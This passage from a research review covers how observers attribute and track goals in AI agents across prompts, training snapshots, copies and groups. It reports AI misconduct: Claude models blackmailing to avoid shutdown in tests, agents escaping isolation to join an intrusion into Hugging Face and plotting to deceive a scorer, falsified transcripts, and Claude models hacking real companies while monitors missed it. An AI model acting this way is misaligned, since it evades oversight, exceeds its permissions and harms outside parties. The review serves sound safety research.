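| Zhang and colleagues | Programs, then permission rules | Weights of the editing model | Unauthorised actions and permitted work completed |

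These measures can give different results for the same agent. The eight-word prompt would score badly on a count of value words but well on the model's own behavioural tests. Any comparison with past behaviour would favour the program with the remembered permission, even though it would do badly on the new permission tests. Several of the models that took over GPT-4o mini's record seemed to recognise the right goal but failed to act on it fully, a failure that asking an agent what its goal is would not reveal.

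When a system can revise the test as well as its behaviour, a rising score is hard to interpret. Pu and colleagues point out that the increase may come from a change in what the test measures.

### Goals that nobody instructed

Most of these experiments begin with a goal or a set of values chosen by the experimenter and measure departures from it, rather than searching for the goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour. Arike and colleagues appeal to Dennett's intentional stance, but their score covers only the instructed goal and its competitor. They acknowledge that they tested only goals given in prompts, not goals a model acquired in training.

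A drift score can fail to distinguish a mistake from a change of goal. Suppose two fund managers each make 30 equal purchases, 20 of the right stocks and 10 of the wrong ones. The first makes its wrong purchases at scattered times, while the second makes all of them at the end. Against a perfect baseline, both have an action score of 1/3.

The method of Orseau and colleagues could distinguish them. If the observer assumes one fixed goal with errors, the best-fitting error rate is one in three. The logarithm of the probability of either manager's purchases is then

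20 ln(2/3) + 10 ln(1/3) ≈ −19.1.

Now suppose the observer allows one switch of goal, treats each of the 29 possible times as equally likely, and assumes an error rate of 5%. For the second manager, the switch at the right time alone contributes

30 ln(0.95) − ln 29 ≈ −4.9.

If the two explanations started out equally likely, the purchases favour a switch by more than a million to one. The first manager's scattered purchases would generally give no such support. The trading experiments recorded the purchases this kind of analysis requires, and the observer could add rival rules to the comparison, such as "copy the record" or "follow the latest email".

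The harder case is an agent that gains a new kind of action. Suppose the fund manager has been told to minimise emissions and then gains the power to vote on company policy. It might buy shares in a polluting firm so it can vote for cleaner policies. Both trading scores would classify the purchase as drift, because they sort stocks by current emissions. As with the cheese that the mouse drags with its straw, the original goal doesn't settle whether emissions prevented by voting count.

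## Experiments on models in training: following a goal while representations change

Training changes a network's weights, unlike prompts and records, which can change a language model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. As the weights change, so does the internal representation that would have to encode any goal. Suppose that at step 1,000 a network has an internal signal for cheese and acts to get cheese. By step 100,000 that signal is gone, and another responds to both cheese and butter. An observer must decide what in the later network corresponds to the old signal before saying whether the goal is the same.

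A layer of a language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers, its *activation*. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, called a *feature*, in the space of these lists. The lists stay the same length throughout training, so the space doesn't change, but what a given direction represents may change.

### Matching features between snapshots

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a formula that predicts some property of the input from the activation. An experimenter can fit a probe to one snapshot (a saved copy of the weights) and apply it to a later one. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. In the early snapshot, the first number is positive when the cheese is on the right, and in the later snapshot, the second number is positive instead. The old probe then does no better than guessing on the later snapshot, while a newly fitted probe is perfect.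 So an old probe can fail because the direction has moved, even though the network has lost no information. Even when a new probe succeeds, the network may not use the information. To test whether it does, the experimenter has to change the activation and watch the behaviour.

Probes track properties that researchers have already named. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. But fitting a separate dictionary to each snapshot makes comparisons between snapshots unreliable. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, so two dictionaries could differ even if the network had not changed.

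A *crosscoder* fits one dictionary to several snapshots at once. If *a*ₜ(*x*) is the activation for token *x* at snapshot *t*, the crosscoder approximates it by

*a*ₜ(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢₜ + *b*ₜ.

The strength *f*ᵢ(*x*) of feature *i* is the same for every snapshot, but its direction *d*ᵢₜ can differ, and *b*ₜ is a constant. Fitting balances accuracy against a penalty for using many features. If a feature does nothing at some snapshot, the penalty shrinks its direction there to almost zero length, so the length indicates whether the feature is present. The result is a translation map like de Blanc's, except that it pairs features by the text they respond to.

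In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied a crosscoder to 32 training snapshots of each of two Pythia models. Some features existed in the random starting weights and later decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most of those remained in more than 60% of the snapshots.

That figure depends on the choice of snapshots. Twenty of the 32 came from before step 10,000 of a 143,000-step run. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would appear in 21 snapshots, or 66%. One that formed at step 14,000 and lasted to the end would appear in only 12, or 38%, even though it was present for 90% of training.

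The directions were less stable. Most features turned nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000 and more slowly afterward, so a probe trained before that step would usually fail after it. The crosscoder still records one continuing feature, because it identifies a feature by when it is active. An observer who matched directions would report that the old feature had vanished and a new one had appeared.

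### Old behaviour from new features

A network can also keep doing a task equally well while the features behind it change. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much switching off a feature would reduce a model's preference for the correct verb, then compared that effect across three snapshots from training.

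Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% in its first 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level until 286 billion. Many of the features with the largest effects mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost only at one. A feature for the word-part "man" had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. An observer who stopped at 4 billion tokens would have concluded that the model no longer used the feature.

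Early in training, the multilingual model BLOOM had separate features for some grammatical roles in particular languages, such as one for the main verb in English. Later, more of its important features worked across several languages, although its accuracy had hardly changed. A model with the goal of avoiding harm might similarly keep that goal after replacing several narrow representations of harm with one general one.

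Bayazit and colleagues warn against reading stable human concepts into such features. People labelled the features from the text that activated them most, and the estimates of causal effect relied on an approximation. Subject–verb agreement is also much easier to score than a goal, since each sentence has one correct verb.

### New features that were there before

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a chat assistant, allows a more direct comparison between two models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using two kinds of crosscoder, each with 73,728 features. One used the standard L1 penalty, which grows with the total length of the active features. The other used BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active.

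| Features present in | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, at similar strength | 53,569 (73%) | 62,373 (85%) |
| Chat model only | 3,176 (4.3%) | 134 (0.2%) |
| Base model only | 1,437 (1.9%) | 5 (under 0.01%) |

The remaining features fit none of these classes. Both columns compare the same two models, so the large difference in how much fine-tuning seems to have added or removed comes from the method.

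Minder and colleagues trace it to two faults in the L1 penalty. First, the penalty can erase a weak feature. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.4 times the feature's length. The best length is then 0.2 below the true strength, which gives 0.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so the feature looks new. Second, the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate features that are active at the same times, each present in only one model. BatchTopK discourages this split because it limits how many features can be active, and the split uses two instead of one.

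To find the false cases, they tested how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. By this test, 67% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features were false, compared with one of BatchTopK's 134. Across five pairs of models, the false share ranged from 49.5% to 98.3% for L1 and from 0% to 13.4% for BatchTopK. However, BatchTopK found no new features in two of the pairs, so it could not have produced false ones there.

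The number of new features also depends on the cutoff. Features are scored from 0 (specific to the chat model) to 1 (equally present in both models). With BatchTopK, 301 Gemma features scored below 0.2 and 3,269 scored below 0.8.

The standard crosscoder handles redrawn categories especially poorly. A feature must have the same strength in both models on any given token, so a direction that stood for cheese in one model and butter in the other would appear as two features, one lost and one gained. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder that looked like this, with one feature in each model and almost the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. The researchers say their method can't distinguish a really new concept from an old one that is now active on different text.

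Other designs relax this restriction or add comparisons. In the dictionary in *Learning to Read Out*, a feature can activate on different tokens at different snapshots and keep the same label. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) follows features as a model learns a series of tasks, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a student model, before and after training, with its teacher.

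### Whether trained values carry over

Researchers can also put a model in a situation unlike its training and see which values its behaviour fits. In reinforcement learning, the classic failure is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a program keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a video game. During training, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same rewards. When they moved the coin, the program still dodged obstacles well but often ran past it to the end.

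Something similar can happen when developers train language models to behave ethically. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios where the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and averaged its rate of misconduct across the three tests.

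| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | (none) | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the AI also giving ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last dataset was the least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests improved scores on the tests but not on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

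The quality of the advice mattered more than its topic. In the last step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In smaller Haiku-class models, the documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

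These successes don't show that trained values usually carry over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents searched for training methods to fix ten known failures, such as deception. The strongest methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models. But the search had selected these methods for their performance, and the failures already had public benchmarks, so the results are compatible with Lindsey's view that generalisation is often poor.

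A model's earlier training also affects which values it learns from a given set of examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their earlier documents had discussed different specifications. As with Armstrong's factory robot, the examples alone didn't determine how to extend the goal to new cases.

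### Changing the representation

Some researchers look for a network's internal representation of its target and edit it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network that guides a mouse through a maze to some cheese. They found eleven channels, or grids of internal values, that tracked where the cheese was. Editing these channels partly redirected the mouse to other squares. This showed that the channels influenced the mouse's behaviour, which a probe alone could not have shown. But they studied a network that was already trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same channels held the target earlier in training.

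Minder and colleagues intervened on the features that chat training seemed to have added to Gemma. When they strengthened a feature for harmful requests and asked "How do I make cheese?", the model first declined to give instructions, citing safety precautions, and then offered some general information. When they strengthened a feature for stereotypes instead, the model warned about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese. The first intervention made the model treat cheese-making as a harmful request, without altering the weights that turn such requests into refusals.

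They also measured how much of the difference between the two models the crosscoder captured. They took activations from the middle of the base model, replaced the part the crosscoder could reconstruct with the chat model's version, and ran the later layers of the chat model on the result. This closed 59% of the gap between the outputs over whole responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. But replacing only the part the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. Searching the dictionary's features for a goal could therefore miss much of what drives behaviour.

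### A new goal or new categories

When training changes a network's behavior, its goal may have changed, or it may be applying the same goal to categories it now draws differently. If the mouse collects butter as well as cheese after further training, it may now have the goal of collecting both, or it may still seek only cheese but classify butter as cheese.

A second task that uses the same category could separate these explanations. Suppose the mouse had earlier learned to avoid cheese whenever a bell rings. If it now also avoids butter when the bell rings, without being trained to, it has probably put butter and cheese in one category. If it avoids only the cheese, it still distinguishes them, and a change of goal is the better explanation.

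If the mouse has an internal signal for cheese that now responds to butter, the experimenter could also switch that signal off when the mouse sees butter. If the mouse then ignores the butter, it was collecting it as cheese, but if it still collects the butter, it has some other reason to do so.

Kutasov and colleagues' results contain evidence for both explanations. Before the new methods, most of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers think the model, acting on its own in the blackmail test, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from other text. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations reduced misconduct, even though the tools weren't useful for the users' requests. Both findings suggest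 that the model already had the relevant values but didn't apply them to this kind of situation.

On the other hand, models that chose blackmail often recognised what they were doing. One wrote that using the engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because its main goal was at stake. After training on the advice data, a model considered the same option and rejected it as manipulative and unethical. This looks more like a change in priorities than in categories, although the first model also called the case an "ethical gray area" and the second did not.

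Written reasoning may become a weaker guide to such differences. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even direct questions about values can get different answers depending on their wording. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models described their own beliefs differently when asked "what do you think?" than when asked "what does Claude think?".

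An experimenter could adapt the bell test by finding a feature that marks an action as seriously wrong in the trained model, matching it to one in the earlier model, and strengthening the matched feature during the blackmail scenario. If the earlier model then refused, training had probably changed mainly what the model recognised as wrong. If it still chose blackmail, training had probably also changed the link between recognising a wrong and avoiding it. The experimenter would first need to check that the matched feature affected the earlier model's other judgements, because a false match could also leave the behaviour unchanged.

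The test also requires the experimenter to separate the network's categories from its goal. A feature near the output might mean only "refuse this", and strengthening it would make almost any model refuse. The experimenter would then conclude that only the categories had changed, even if the goal had changed too. A feature is more likely to represent a category if it also affects how the model sorts cases when there is nothing to refuse, such as when labelling events in a news report.

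## Copies, subagents and groups: formal accounts and observed incidents

In experiments on a model in training, researchers assume they know which network to examine. When an agent copies itself, delegates part of its work or joins a group, the observer must also decide which system has the goal. If a mouse and its helper bring home cheese together, the goal of getting cheese could belong to the mouse, to the helper, to each of them separately or only to the pair.

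### Redrawing the boundary

In 2020 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant introduced *Cartesian frames*, which let an observer move the boundary between an agent and its surroundings while describing the same world. A frame over a set *W* of possible worlds consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of ways its environment could be, and a rule that gives a world *a* · *e* for each option *a* in *A* and environment *e* in *E*.

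Suppose the mouse and the helper can each go left or right, and the cheese is on the left or the right, so *W* has eight worlds. (The example is not Garrabrant's.) If the pair is the agent, it has four options and its environment has two states. If the mouse alone is the agent, it has two options and its environment, which includes the helper, has four states.

Garrabrant's definition makes the mouse a *subagent* of the pair. Let *F* be the environment of the larger agent, and let *Y* be the possible states of whatever the larger agent contains besides the smaller one. The smaller agent is a subagent if

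*a* · (*y*, *f*) = (*a* ⋄ *y*) ⋆ *f*.

On the right, ⋄ combines the smaller agent's option with the rest of the larger agent to give one of the larger agent's options, and ⋆ combines that option with the environment to give a world. On the left, *y* and *f* both belong to the smaller agent's environment. The definition treats options that always lead to the same worlds as one option.

*Y* can have just one member, in which case the smaller agent differs only in having fewer options. A mouse that has committed to going right is therefore a subagent of the uncommitted mouse. The mouse without a straw is likewise a subagent of the mouse with one, as long as *W* included straws from the start.

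The frames describe what each agent can bring about, not what it wants. They are the same whether the helper wants the cheese for the mouse, for itself or not at all, so the observer has to add the utility functions.

When two agents are exact copies, a frame may not show which of them is choosing. If the helper runs the mouse's program on the same inputs, the two always move together, and only four of the eight worlds can occur. One observer may say that the pair chooses between going left and going right, and another that the mouse chooses and the helper follows. Both descriptions give the same frame, with two options and two states of the environment. They give different frames only when the copies receive different inputs and can move differently.

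*Embedded Agency* discusses goals in two further problems. One is *robust delegation*, in which an agent builds a successor or helper, perhaps more capable than itself, and wants it to pursue the agent's own goal. Part of the difficulty is trusting the successor's proofs. Another part is that the agent usually has to choose its helper by an imperfect measure, and the candidates that score best tend to have benefited from the measure's errors. If scores are the sum of ability and luck, and both follow bell curves of equal width, a helper that scores 10 points above average has an expected ability only 5 points above average.

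*Subsystem alignment* concerns parts of an agent that work against the whole. An agent can build such a part by accident. If it searches through many programs for one that does well at a task, it may select one whose goal only happened to match the task during the search, like the video-game program that ran past the coin.

### A group with a veto

Even when every member of a group has a fixed utility function, the group may not have one. Wentworth argued this in *Why Subagents?* (2019), using groups that act only when no member objects. In the example below, a group of two swaps what it holds for something else only if neither member would be worse off. The numbers are not Wentworth's.

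| Food | Value to first member | Value to second member |
|---|---|---|
| Bran | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese | 3 | 1 |
| Nut | 1 | 3 |
| Larger nut | 2 | 4 |

The group will swap bran for cheese or for a nut. Once it has cheese, the first member vetoes swapping it for a nut, and once it has a nut, the second vetoes swapping it for cheese. The first member also vetoes swapping cheese for the larger nut, so the group has a preferential gap of the kind Thornley described, rather than being indifferent.

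Suppose some utility function *U* over foods explained these choices. The group won't swap a nut for cheese, so *U*(nut) would have to be at least *U*(cheese). It also won't swap cheese for the larger nut, so *U*(cheese) would have to be at least *U*(larger nut). The ordinary nut would then be at least as good as the larger one, although both members would give something extra to trade up.

Nobody can use the group as a money pump, because no swap makes either member worse off. But its choices depend on the order of the offers. If the group is offered cheese and then a nut, it ends up with cheese. An exact copy that gets the same offers in reverse order ends up with a nut. An observer who saw only these results would attribute opposite preferences to two identical groups. Including the group's current holding in each outcome would make a utility function possible again, but it would be a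 function of histories, not just of foods.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that members who can make binding agreements often gain by giving up their vetoes in advance. Suppose a coin toss will give the group either cheese or a nut, and a stranger will then offer a feast of the other food. A feast of nuts is worth 2 to the first member and 10 to the second, while a feast of cheese is worth 10 to the first and 2 to the second. With vetoes, the group refuses both feasts, and each member expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If both waive their vetoes beforehand, each expects (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The group then acts as if it were maximising the sum of its members' utilities.

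This pressure towards a single utility function exists only when the members foresee the offers and can bind their later selves. If jam becomes available and the agreement doesn't cover it, the members' vetoes apply again.

Copying the first member changes nothing in a group with vetoes, because the copy objects to exactly the same swaps. But in a group that adds up utilities, the copy changes the group's goal, even though no member's goal has changed. The first member's utilities now count twice, so cheese and the ordinary nut, which used to tie at 4, now score 7 and 5.

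### Counting language-model agents

Applying such a rule to language-model agents requires deciding how many agents there are and which of today's agents are the same as yesterday's. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, set four conditions for this. An observer must be able to distinguish the agent from its surroundings (identifiability), recognise it throughout a single run (continuity), recognise it across separate runs (persistence), and describe it without contradiction (consistency).

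They argue that all four conditions are hard for language-model agents to meet. The underlying model keeps no record between calls, generates its words partly at random, reacts to small changes in phrasing and interacts with the world only through text. If someone sends two similar requests, the replies may not show whether the same agent answered both. A memory file helps, but the agent's apparent persistence then depends partly on whoever selects and summarises its contents.

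Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose that a self consists of memories, beliefs about itself, goals, and a way of treating all these as its own. Under their criterion, two systems have the same self to the extent that these contents are similar and play similar causal roles, whatever their history. Even memories of events that never happened count if the system holds them as its own and acts on them.

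They contrast this self with three other things an observer might track: the model (the trained weights), the persona (a character that many runs can share), and the instance (here, one continuing run). The table applies each view to four changes, but the verdicts are not Yoshizawa and Kanai's.

| Change | Same model? | Same instance? | Same persona? | Same self by contents and roles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
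| A copy starts from a saved state | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until the copies diverge |
| Somebody erases the memory file during a run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much less so |
| A new model takes over the memory file | No | No | If it behaves alike | If it uses the memories alike |
| The agent gains new tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the old contents keep their roles |

The third row describes a model that inherits another model's record and sometimes, through it, that model's drift. Yoshizawa and Kanai would say that the contents have survived but their roles may have changed.

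There is little disagreement that an agent given new tools is still the same agent, but new tools create serious problems for definitions of a goal. Showing that an agent has persisted therefore doesn't show that its goal has.

Using Yoshizawa and Kanai's criterion to identify "the same agent" also risks circularity. Goals are among the contents they compare, so an agent that loses its goal is to that extent a different self. An observer who used the criterion would then find that agents keep their goals partly because keeping them is part of the test for being the same agent. Tracking the instance or the model avoids this, though one model can run thousands of instances with conflicting instructions.

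### Seven hundred agents and one motive

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for the evaluation organisation METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

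Their evidence consisted of about 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They first had to establish which agent had written each message. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to an agent in their transcripts, and concluded that a name on the board usually referred to one agent.

In one awkward case, an organiser passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer called the organiser "my predecessor" and went on to direct much of the work. In another, an agent lost part of its memory in a reset and then puzzled over messages it had written but did not remember sending. In Yoshizawa and Kanai's view, this agent became continuous with the earlier writer only if it accepted those messages as its own past and acted on them.

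The investigators concluded, partly from what the agents wrote, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and cared less about stealing solutions. Many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so there was nothing useful to steal. They had also already worked out the expected answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. Before the intrusion, the group had mostly worked on ways to deceive this scorer.

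As far as the investigators could tell, no such scorer existed, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. The attributed goal therefore explains the behaviour only if the agents falsely believed that the scorer existed. An observer who assumed that the agents understood the test would have found their effort pointless.

To see how common the motive was, the investigators had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

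| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test's target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, and the average agent had between three and four. When the model had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to separate, since a record of another attempt might also reveal how the scorer worked. They didn't have time to check the labels in detail. "Learning how the test was scored" is therefore a fair summary of the group, though it fits perhaps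 four in ten of the agents poorly.

It is also unclear whether each agent was pursuing its own score or the group's success. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the others information. In the clearest cases, though, these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances. One that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, which thought its answer would very probably pass, abandoned a risky experiment just before submitting. Both choices are consistent with an agent that puts its own score first and the group's success second.

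Other evidence points to more concern for the group. Agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no attempts to benefit from others' work without contributing. This may be because OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some settings, but the investigation did not cover training.

The group also had no settled way of deciding. One agent asked for consent before emailing a stranger, another vetoed the plan on ethical grounds, and the first complied. Another time, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. Modelling all 700 agents with a single utility function would mean treating these as the same decision procedure. The causal algorithm would also be hard to apply, because it merges agents that share a utility and it isn't clear that these agents did.

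### What the models took to be real

Another set of incidents centred on a false belief about the surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated.

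In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised this judgement. It now attributed the behaviour to reasoning biased towards whatever let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. The assigned goal was the same in both accounts, but they differed on how far the models' stated beliefs explained their actions.

One test presented each output from the incident separately to fresh instances of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved. They judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its actions. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the accumulated record.

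The researchers also edited the record and reran the model from chosen points. When they strengthened the signs that the situation was real just before the model committed to a harmful plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from going ahead, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

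Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged the target (from 69% to 67%). Its belief about whether it had permission mattered much more, since a notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23% and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

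A third model, used only for research, stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, but it always did so if they wrote into its reasoning that the target was real. The model may therefore have had a firm aversion to attacking real targets, as an observer might have inferred from the original record alone, but it seldom came to believe that its target was real.

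### Evidence that nobody planned

These incidents have an advantage over most experiments because the systems at risk were real and no experimenter had designed the situation to produce the behaviour. A reconstruction loses this advantage. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. In every run where Mythos 5.1 took such an action, it had correctly said that its environment was fake.

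When the incidents happened, nobody ran the same agents under different conditions. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Reruns with an edited record supply part of the missing comparison, but they start partway through, with the model's earlier actions already in its context, which can change the result considerably. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it.

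The agents also wrote much of the evidence about themselves. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the messages, actions and results. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In the OpenAI case, at least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small tests. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and it was one of the models involved.

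The OpenAI investigators could not rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. With access to the model, they could have told some agents that the test checked only the final answer. Agents that wanted to pass would then have had little reason to keep investigating the scorer, while those that wanted to help other agents, or were exploring, might have continued.
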